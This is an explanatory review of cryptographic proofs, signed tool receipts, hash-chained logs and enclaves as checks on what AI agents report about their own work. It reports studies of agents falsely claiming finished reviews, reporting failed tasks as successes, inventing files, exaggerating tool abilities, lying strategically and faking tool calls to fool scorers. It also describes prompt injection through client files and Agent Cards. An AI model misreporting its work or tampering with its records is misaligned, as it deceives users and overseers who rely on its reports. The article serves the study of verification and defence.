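# Cryptographic proof in place of self-report in multi-agent AI systems

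## Self-reports between agents, and what a cryptographic proof adds

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, most of them running on large language models, that divide a job and pass the results to one another. In one common arrangement, a planner agent splits up the job and specialist agents do the parts. Suppose a planner at a brokerage is preparing a share order for a client. The brokerage limits each client's open orders to $1 million, and only a specialist agent can read the client's file. The planner asks the specialist whether the new order would stay within the limit. The specialist answers "checked, within the limit", and the planner places the order.

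The planner cannot tell from that exchange whether the specialist opened the file, read the right line or added correctly. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes two ways agents settle such questions today: the agent with the data sends all of it, or the other agent accepts its statement without proof. Sending the file would let the planner do the sum itself, but would also reveal a client's finances when the planner needs only a yes or no. Several proposals offer a third way. In Gopalakrishna's, a "proof gateway", the specialist sends a cryptographic proof that the hidden total is below the cap, in the form of data that the planner's side can check mechanically. Related proposals use signed logs, secure hardware or random re-checks so that agents don't have to take each other's word.

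### Five kinds of self-report

A self-report is a statement by an agent, or by the company running it, about its own abilities, actions, resource use or results, including facts that only it can see. A misreport is a self-report that differs from the facts, intentionally or not. Five kinds of misreport are possible in the brokerage example.

| Kind of self-report | What the specialist might claim | What would settle it |
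|---|---|---|
| Ability | "I check client limits accurately" | Its success rate on similar files |
| Action taken | "I opened the file and added up the orders" | A record of the steps it ran |
| Resources used | "The check took 40,000 tokens" (the word fragments that providers bill for) | The meter on the machine that ran the model |
| Private fact | "The client's total is under $1 million" | The client's file |
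| Share of a joint result | "My check prevented the loss" | How the job would have gone without it |

Claims of ability come first in practice, because the planner has to pick a specialist before asking it anything. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google released in April 2025, a provider publishes an "Agent Card", a small file with the agent's name, description and skills. The provider writes those fields in free text, and the planner's language model reads them to choose which agent to call. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the card has no field for how often a skill succeeds, so a reliable agent and one that overstates its abilities publish the same card.

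An agent's report of an action can be wrong even when the work is right. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checks ten claims by agents in a live system that they had fixed a fault. In two cases, the fix was missing from the file the agent named. The agent might have edited the wrong file, or edited the right one and reported the wrong name, and inspecting the code alone could not show which.

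### Error, manipulation and strategy

Misreports have three causes, and the remedies differ.

The first is plain error. Mittal imagines a planner that delegates part of a contract review to an agent on a small, cheap model. The agent returns a fluent summary that confuses which party indemnifies which. It is wrong and shows no doubt, but it isn't trying to deceive. Mittal calls this fault "confident-wrong". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measures a related fault, in which agents falsely claim to have completed work although nobody pressed them or told them to lie. Errors also accumulate as agents pass work along a chain. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. In documentation quoted in the overclaiming paper, Anthropic acknowledges that its Opus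 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Third parties usually manipulate an agent through prompt injection. They plant text in material the agent will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. An attacker might hide an instruction in the client's file for the specialist to report every total as within the limit. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) shows that Agent Cards can also carry such text, so an attacker can influence a planner before it has called any outside agent.

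Strategic misreporting means making a false report that serves the reporter's own objective. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would complete a CAPTCHA for it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which GPT-5-nano announced a catch of one fish but took five, having worked out that five would bring the highest return without collapsing the lake's fish stock.

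It is often hard to tell which cause is at work. In that game, between 23% and 55% of the broken announcements, depending on the model, came with reasoning that never referred to the announcement. These could be lies, or the agent could have lost track of what it had said. In the simulated markets of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made false claims more often just after they had looked up the relevant facts. That makes it less likely that they simply forgot to check, but it doesn't establish intent, since agents may check most when a situation is already confusing.

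Most defences work against only some causes of false self-reports. A better model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't stop a provider that profits from overstating. Fines and lost reputation deter deliberate misreporting, but they punish the victim when injected text caused the false report. Taking a majority vote among several agents helps against independent errors, but Mittal notes that agents with shared training data tend to fail on the same inputs. By contrast, where a cryptographic proof can cover a statement, a false one fails the check whatever led the agent to make it.

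### Three weaknesses of an agent's word

Gopalakrishna gives three reasons why a natural-language assurance makes a poor basis for trust.

An attacker can induce a false self-report. The specialist uses the same model to read the untrusted text and to report "within the limit", so whoever controls the text may control the report. Moving the check into a small, fixed program with no language model removes that route of attack.

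An agent's self-report has no error bound. Language models give varying answers and are unreliable on exact numerical checks. Asking again yields another sample, and nobody can state the probability that another agent will accept a false "within the limit". A proof system has a stated bound on that probability, which its designers can make as small as they like.

The self-report "checked, within the limit" also binds nobody. It doesn't specify which limit, which version of the rule or which order the specialist meant, and the specialist's operator can disown it afterwards. A signature would establish who sent it but wouldn't make it less vague.

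### The tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the input, or find two inputs with the same hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. A2A lets providers sign their Agent Cards this way. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that such a signature shows where the card came from and that nobody has altered it since, but that its list of skills may still be false.

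A commitment is a short value that fixes data so that nobody can change it later, and it can keep the data hidden in the meantime. As a toy example, suppose the client's total is 735, in thousands of dollars. The specialist picks a random number, 482, and writes the two together as 735482. As a stand-in for a hash function, it squares this number and keeps the remainder after division by 9,973. The result is 7572, which the specialist sends to the planner along with its answer. Later an auditor asks for the figure behind the answer. The specialist reveals 735 and 482, and the auditor repeats the calculation and gets 7572. If the specialist had claimed 736 with the same random number, the result would have been 6637.

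The random number keeps the total secret. Without it, the planner could hash every possible total from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched. The toy function is far too weak, because about two hundred pairs of three-digit numbers lead to 7572 and a cheat could quickly find another pair. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, which makes that search infeasible. The random number also has to be much longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a use of the same device in diplomacy, where a state commits to its full account at the start and reveals it piece by piece as talks progress.

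Opening a commitment reveals the committed data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a prover, the party making a claim, convince a verifier, the party checking it, that the claim is true without revealing anything else. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) formally states the standard definition, which has three parts. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have produced everything it saw without the prover's secret, so it learns nothing about that secret.

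The last part sounds paradoxical until one sees it in numbers. Gopalakrishna works through a small case of a scheme by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret number. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The secret is 7, and the public value is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. (With numbers of realistic size, nobody can get from the public value back to the secret.) The exchange then has three moves and a check:

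1. The prover picks a one-time random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so this loses nothing.)
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵. Both leave 9, and it accepts.

A prover who doesn't know the secret, 7, can prepare a first message that suits one particular challenge but not two, because anyone with valid answers to two challenges after the same first message could calculate the secret from them. A cheat therefore succeeds one time in eleven in this toy example, and practically never with full-sized numbers. The exchange is also zero-knowledge. Anybody can forge a record of it by choosing the challenge and answer first and then working out a first message to fit, so the verifier learns nothing about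 the secret from the record. The verifier is convinced only because the prover had to send the first message before seeing the challenge.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for a live exchange. The prover computes the challenge by hashing the statement and its own first message, so the whole proof becomes one message that anyone can check later. If the hash also includes the order number, the version of the rule and the names of the two agents, the proof is valid only for that request. This answers the complaint that an assurance binds nobody.

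A SNARK is a short, non-interactive proof that a computation was correct, and checking it is much faster than repeating the computation. To make one, the prover must rewrite the computation as a long list of equations over whole numbers, and then show that it knows values for all the intermediate steps that satisfy every equation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving an AI computation takes several orders of magnitude longer than running it.

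An alternative is an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. Remote attestation lets an outsider learn what is running there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the outsider sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report with that number and a hash of the code it loaded. The outsider checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash matches a program it has approved, and that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report. Enclaves are fast, but the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the enclave's design, whereas a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematical assumptions.

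### What a valid proof covers

A proof shows that one exact formal statement is true, not that the agent is honest in general. In the brokerage, the statement would be roughly "the prover knows a total and a random number that together produce this commitment, and the total lies between 0 and 1,000." If the client's file shows 1,210 and the specialist commits to 735, the proof still verifies because the statement is true. The statement doesn't require source integrity, meaning that the value in the proof is the one held in the system of record. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the computation needed to make proofs.

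The same holds when the proof covers a whole message or program. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that a delegating agent attach a proof that the task it passes on obeys an agreed policy. They concede that hallucinated or malicious content will still yield a valid proof if it fits the policy. Enclaves have a similar limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as aiming to guarantee that a "correctly constructed" program runs as instructed, which does not protect against bugs in the program itself.

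A cryptographic proof can replace a self-report only if someone can turn the claim into a formal statement. This is easy for a claim that a private number is within a limit. It also works for a token count if somebody trusts the meter. "I check client limits accurately" must first be replaced with a score on a fixed test, and the proof then covers only the score. An agent's share of a joint result can be proved only after the parties agree on a formula for it. Gopalakrishna gives the appropriateness of a message to a client as an example of a claim that can't be formalized. Even when a proof is valid, the agent can still write whatever it likes in the text around it.

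The idea of having software agents prove things about themselves predates language models. By 2005, Zwierko and Kotulski had proposed it in *Security of mobile agents* for programs that moved between computers to shop or negotiate for an owner. They worried that a computer along the route might tamper with the program. In their scheme, the owner splits a secret into shares and builds the agent so that it can regenerate its own shares only if its code is unaltered and its execution state is proper. The next computer supplies a missing share, and the agent reassembles the secret and proves that it knows it through a challenge-and-response exchange much like Schnorr's, which an altered agent fails. The scheme detects tampering but doesn't prevent it, and a hostile computer could still delete the agent. Passing the check shows that the program is intact, but not that it does its task well.

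## How agents misstate their work and their abilities

To count misreports, researchers need a factual record that the agent did not write. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use the log of the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to open a file, run a search or change a database. Others inspect the database afterwards, or give the agent an impossible task and see what it reports.

### Claims of finished work

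*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave agents folders of files to review. The tasks included turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and auditing a billing service's code for security holes. Every tool worked, and the files for each task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

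A program checked the logs of all 1,140 runs and counted a file as read if a single line unique to that file had appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A language model then sorted these incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user. In 52.8% of them the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. The agent's report was therefore misleading in about 80% of incomplete runs, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

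The models misled in different ways. When Opus 5 had skipped files, it either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but said nothing about the gap in 66%. In a proof-based scheme, a verifier can reject a false claim, but it can't reject a report for leaving something out unless the parties agreed beforehand that every report must list the files the agent read.

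Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files. They missed 58%, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but they had warned their users.

Dividing the work among several agents did not stop the misleading reports. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to use subagents. More runs covered every file when subagents were required. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model, and the Claude models misled more often than when they worked alone.

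Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so miscounting a file or two is a poor explanation for the false claims. The paper does not infer whether the agents meant to mislead. It suggests that training may reward reports that look finished, but does not test this. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and tried to correct the problem by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 94% of their incomplete runs.

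Comparing the report with the log was enough to expose these claims. But a log of opened files shows little about how carefully the agent read them. In 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read fewer than half of the lines.

The 67.9% figure comes from tasks with large, nested folders, which the researchers chose because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The figure is therefore not a rate for agents' work in general. For ordinary use, the paper cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

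### Failures reported as successes

Other tasks leave a result that anyone with access can inspect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the systems they were working on. One set of 9,876 runs, from eight families of models, used tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent reported success in its closing message, for example by telling a customer about a refund that was not in the database. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

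The other set came from AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in personal apps such as email and payments. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, and automatic tests check whether it did the task. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry, the agent had written "success".

That number is a share of failures, not of all runs. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani kept only the two agent designs, out of four, that ever wrote "fail", and excluded 3,120 runs that stopped without an entry.

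Much of this looks like a failure to check. In its failed runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action should have worked, and did not look up whether it had. The telecoms tasks were an exception, and in those the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only 3% of telecoms failures came with a claim of success, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. Perhaps agents report more honestly when the other party can check the result, but this was a single domain with 15 such cases, and Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis.

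Comparing the claim with the database would have caught these failures, but only if someone had specified the correct final state. Benchmarks include that specification, but real customers' requests usually don't.

### Hidden failures and invented files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents built on 11 models with 200 tasks that could not be completed as written, in fields such as medicine, law and economics. GPT-5 judged whether the final answers disclosed the problem. The title borrows from research on organisations, where "upward" deception means a subordinate hiding bad news from a superior.

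| What stood in the way | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool did not work | Answered anyway | 63% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered anyway | 76% |
| The file would not open, but a similarly named one would | Answered from the other file | 54% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Left out the failed download | 72% |
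| | Invented the file and saved it | 22% |
| The file to download did not exist | Left out the failed download | about 60% |
| | Invented the file and saved it | about 45% |

The instructions caused some of the concealment. Many of the tasks with a broken tool or an unhelpful file required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, so an agent that followed the instructions had nowhere to mention the failure. When the researchers dropped the format for three of the models, the rate of undisclosed failure fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but 25–50% of answers still didn't disclose the problem.

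The agents often had access to the truth. In one log, the line "Dose found: None" comes just before the agent names a specific dose of the blood thinner Xarelto. Guo and colleagues offer a milder explanation than lying. Training favours answers that look complete, and the model may treat a tool's short error message as a minor glitch.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, reused these tasks but dropped the word "deception", defining the fault as a mismatch between the report and the log. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three small open models to flag runs at risk of such a mismatch. When the classifier flagged a run, the system asked the agent to review what it had done. This reduced false reports of completion by 41% on average. The result doesn't show whether the false reports were intentional, since an agent that had deliberately misreported its work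 might also correct its report when challenged.

For most of these tasks, the log would have been enough, because it contains the error message and the name of the file the agent opened. Checking only the state of the system could do harm, because an invented medical record saved in the right folder under the requested name would pass a check that the file exists. The checker also has to know where the contents came from.

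### Ten announced repairs

All of these results come from tests that researchers designed. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* instead examines a live system, where a coordinating agent announced repairs to the other agents on its platform. The paper extracts from 179 announcements ten claims to have changed a specific piece of code. The main check was whether the file the agent named contained the promised safeguard, and four of the ten claims failed it.

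The sample was only ten claims, so the paper's 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from 12% to 74%. The authors point out that their records contained no other claims of this kind, but the result is still a weak guide to other systems.

The four failures are also less damning than they sound, because by the paper's own breakdown no claimed repair was clearly missing. In two cases the safeguard was in a different file. In a third it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder outside the search. The researchers could not reproduce their verdict on the fourth, because the code they were looking for was there.

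Another of its checks seems to be reversed. It required the file's last change to come at or after the announcement, but an honest agent would normally make the repair before announcing it.

A human author of the paper also operates the announcing agent, and the authors did all the checking themselves. Nothing in the study suggests that the agent's errors were strategic, but they show that an agent's directions to its own work can be wrong, which is a problem for any other agent that relies on them. An ordinary version history, which records every change to every file, would probably have shown whether each of the ten claims was true.

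### Claims about ability

When an agent claims an ability, there is no finished job to compare the claim with. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore tested twenty real tools before opening the market, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. They ran each tool on thirty products or accounts and noted which of twelve fields, such as price or rating, it returned. This gave them 360 questions for each platform and a record of which tools could answer each one. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of them, and four could answer none.

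Each tool then got a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a real output record from its own tool, every rival's description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only objective was to be selected more often, and its prompt contained no instruction to be honest and no suggestion to exaggerate. The buyer agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, saw only the descriptions. The experiment had 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyers and two platforms.

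The study separates honesty from accuracy. A claim counts against honesty if the field is missing from the record the seller saw, and against accuracy if the tool fails to return the field for most products or accounts. Accuracy fell under all five seller models. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions averaged 0.4 inaccurate claims each. By the last rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

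The gap in honesty was wider still. The final Amazon descriptions had 4.7 claims each that went against the seller's own record under Gemini 3.8 Flash, and at most 0.8 under any other model. (A single record can lack a field that the tool usually returns, so a few of these claims may have been true.)

Under the four more restrained models, buyers got their answers about as often as before, although the best tool often lost customers to other capable ones. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. Buyers then mostly took whichever tool was listed first, and their success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to what random choice would give. One tool, a database of sellers' contact details, could not answer any of the questions, yet it won customers in rounds when its seller described it as a product scraper. Tang and colleagues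 compare the result to a market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and better quality no longer wins sales.

Of these studies of tools and tasks, this one gives the best evidence that agents misreport because they benefit from it. The Gemini sellers could see the record that contradicted their claims. They exaggerated more when the prompt added that revenue depended entirely on being selected, and much less when they were asked to claim only what the tool returned. But the researchers measured what the sellers wrote, not why, and each seller began every round with no memory of the last. The platform's log would settle these claims too, but the buyer doesn't have it. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish each tool's actual outputs next to its description.

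Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how easily false claims sway a buyer. They simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors. The researchers wrote the false claims themselves. Some businesses advertised fake Michelin listings or invented reviews. Others warned of food poisoning at competitors, or put prompt injections in their descriptions.

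Prompt injections often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them.

The researchers wrote the lies, so the experiment did not test whether seller agents would lie unprompted. A buyer that resists loud marketing can still miss a false claim. The buyers in *Toolflation* ran on newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and still chose badly, because "returns the bestseller rank" reads the same whether or not it is true. Records of past runs would expose that claim if it were false, but they would not expose a fake Michelin listing, for which the buyer needs confirmation from Michelin.

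### Why a second model is a weak check

A common safeguard is to have another language model judge whether the agent did its job. If the judge is given only the agent's final message, it can assess only how plausible the message sounds, because an honest report and a false one can both say "I have reviewed every file."

Advani found that judges did badly even with much more to read. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, judged tau2-bench runs from full or partial transcripts. Their scores measured how likely they were to rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing at random would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best score was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 when the closing message was removed from the transcript. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification did not help.

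Confident wording seems to mislead the judges. They rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended by claiming success than when it ended by admitting failure. Such a judge penalises agents for telling the truth. If developers also used it to reward agents in training, it could teach them to overclaim.

Advani also reports a score of 0.54 for the best judge on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that sample had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5.

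A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges on tau2-bench, scoring 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were wrong. Like the judges, it depends on surface features. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the classifier and the judges each changed their verdicts in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. The classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on a model's internal activations doesn't rely on wording alone, and it beat their best judge by a modest margin. But it needs access to those activations, which a planner using another company's agent won't have.

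Language models are more useful as judges of an agent's report when another source supplies the facts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a program first determined which files the agent had opened. The language model judge then only had to decide what the report claimed about those files, which it could do by reading the report.

Comparing an agent's report with its log works only if the log is genuine, because a faked entry will match the false report it supports. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The overclaiming paper cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence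 of faked tool calls.

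## Signed records of what an agent did

An agent that writes its own log can also fake it. The simplest remedy is to have another party that observed the action write and sign the record. A planner can then ignore an agent's claim to have acted unless it matches a record that the agent could not have produced.

### A receipt for one tool call

When a language model uses a tool, for example to find a user's emails from Alice, it only writes a request. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the request and returns the result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses this split to check the model's output.

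1. The model requests an email search.
2. The runtime runs the search and finds three emails.
3. The runtime writes a receipt. It contains an ID, the tool's name, hashes of the request and the raw result, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as the sender's name, and the time.
4. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
5. The model receives the search result and the receipt's ID, and cites the ID in its answer.
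6. A checking program compares the answer with the receipt. "Alice sent five emails" fails because the receipt says three. "I also searched your calendar" fails because there is no receipt for that search.

The signature here is an HMAC, a hash of the data combined with a secret key. The same key makes and checks it, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable when a company checks its own model, but an outsider can't rely on the receipts as proof.

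Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each. The planted errors were simple, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", so the detection rates for real mistakes could be lower.

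Basu writes that changing a receipt's result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count without breaking the signature. A checker would notice only by recounting the results in the raw output.

### Who holds the key

Basu's receipts protect against the model but not against the company that runs it, because that company holds the key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) finds the same weakness in most projects that issue receipts for agents' actions.

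| Who signs | Examples | Who could forge a record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | Whoever controls the agent |
| The platform that runs the agent | Agent Receipts | The operator |
| A relay that the operator installs | Pipelock, AgentROA | The operator |
| The service that the agent calls | Signet, Sello | The service |

Sello is Figuera's own design. When an agent calls a payment service, for example, the service writes a receipt with hashes of what it received and returned. It signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log. The service gets the owner's encryption key from the agent's access token, which the token's issuer has signed, so the agent can't substitute another key and hide the receipts from its owner. The log adds its own timestamp, so someone who steals the service's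 key can't backdate receipts to before the theft.

The owner still has to trust the service, which could collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. Services must also agree to issue receipts, and Figuera concedes that none has a reason to do so today.

A verifier needs to know whose key made a signature. Budzyn and colleagues propose that a trusted issuer sign a credential for each agent, and that verifiers check both the issuer's signature and whether the issuer has since revoked the credential. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic already signs its models' reasoning, and that Google signs its models' reasoning and tool requests. These signatures let the provider's servers recognise the text when a customer sends it back, but they don't prove to a third party where it came from.

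### Chaining the records

The keeper of a log can still remove a receipt if each one is signed separately. A hash chain makes the removal detectable by computing each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Gopalakrishna's log uses the rule hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ), where ‖ joins the two values end to end.

The toy hash function from the commitment example, which squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 9,973, shows how this works. Suppose the brokerage's log contains three orders, of 120, 300 and 250 thousand dollars. The hash of 120 is 4427. Appending 300 to that hash gives 4427300, whose hash is 8294. Appending 250 to 8294 gives 8294250, whose hash is 7010.

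| Entry | Original order | Original hash | Order after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 4427 | 120 | 4427 |
| 2 | 300 | 8294 | 100 | 3985 |
| 3 | 250 | 7010 | 250 | 4728 |

Suppose someone changes the second order to 100. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 3985 where the log has 8294, and detects the edit. If the cheat also replaces 8294 with 3985, the mismatch moves to the third entry. If the cheat recomputes that entry's hash too, the chain is consistent again but ends in 4728 instead of 7010, so only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash can detect the edit.

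An operator can rewrite its own log unless an outsider holds a recent hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests storing the latest hash in a public log or in storage that blocks later changes, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log that stays within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

### Proof of what a web server sent

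Most web services don't sign receipts. TLSNotary is a protocol for proving what a server sent without changing the server. It builds on TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains the protocol in detail.

A saved copy of an ordinary TLS session doesn't prove to others what the server sent. The visitor and the server share the keys that authenticate their messages, so the visitor could forge a reply. TLSNotary adds a third party, the notary, to prevent this.

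1. The agent and the notary open the connection together, so that neither can complete the session alone. They use secure multi-party computation, a way for several parties to compute a result without showing one another their inputs. To the server, this looks like an ordinary connection.
2. The agent sends its request and reads the reply. The notary cannot read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
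4. The agent shows the verifier only the relevant parts, such as a share price, and keeps its password hidden. The verifier checks those parts against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

The verifier has to trust the notary not to help the agent fake a session. The verifier also learns only what the server sent, which may be wrong.

### Covering a whole agent

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs of this kind into "verifiable execution traces" (VET) that cover every step an agent takes. The paper assumes that the host, the company whose machines run the agent, is fully malicious and may swap the model, alter its inputs or invent its outputs. It cites developers who impersonated their own agents for profit. VET still requires trust in the notary and in the outside companies that supply the model and data.

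The agent's developer publishes an identity document that lists the model, each tool and how to check each one's output. A hash of this document is the agent's identity, so changing the model or a tool changes the identity. Each call to the model or a tool produces a proof. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that the steps are consistent, for example that the order sent to the exchange is the one the model wrote.

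Different parts of the agent need different proofs. Grigor and colleagues estimate the cost of each.

| Part of the agent | Kind of proof | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model or tool that handles private data | Notarised TLS session | 2–5 times |
| Remote tool that supplies public data | Relay inside an enclave | About the same |
| Model or tool on the host's own machine | Enclave | 1–1.3 times |
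| Very small model or tool on the host's machine | SNARK | 100–10,000 times |

The relay handles unencrypted data, so a leak from the enclave would expose it. A leak matters little when the data is public prices, but it could reveal a password or a private prompt.

The researchers measured how much notarisation slowed sessions with five commercial models. The first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call, and the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long. The slowdown grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with each message, and all of it has to pass through the joint computation with the notary. By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long, although the paper describes the overhead as typically below that. Notarisation increased the time for a reply from 4.6 seconds to 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.8 to 5.9 for Mistral's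 smallest model. Summarising older messages would limit the growth.

As a demonstration, Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade. It fetches market data through an enclave relay and gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 over a notarised session. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally. The average was 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also went through the relay.

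A malicious host could still run the agent ten times and publish only the decision it prefers, with a valid proof, or reuse an old proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Anyone relying on VET must also trust that the provider ran the model it named.

### An audit that hides the messages

In *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, Jing and Qi (2025) try to let an auditor check a conversation without reading it. Their system works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. After a conversation ends, the agent produces a SNARK and sends it to the auditor with a count of the messages of each type and a hash of each message. The auditor learns that the counts are correct for some set of hidden messages with those hashes.

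Jing and Qi set out to provide proofs of how many tokens an agent used and of whether its output is authentic, which would help with billing. But the computation they specify only counts message types. It accepts messages of at most 64 bytes that contain only a type, whereas a real tool call also includes arguments.

The hashes also hide very little. The system recognises only eight message types and adds no random number before hashing, so an auditor can find each message's type by trying all eight.

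A larger problem is that the agent chooses which messages go into the proof. The protocol doesn't require the auditor to compare the hashes with the other agent's copy of the conversation. An agent could leave messages out, or prove the correct counts for a conversation that never took place.

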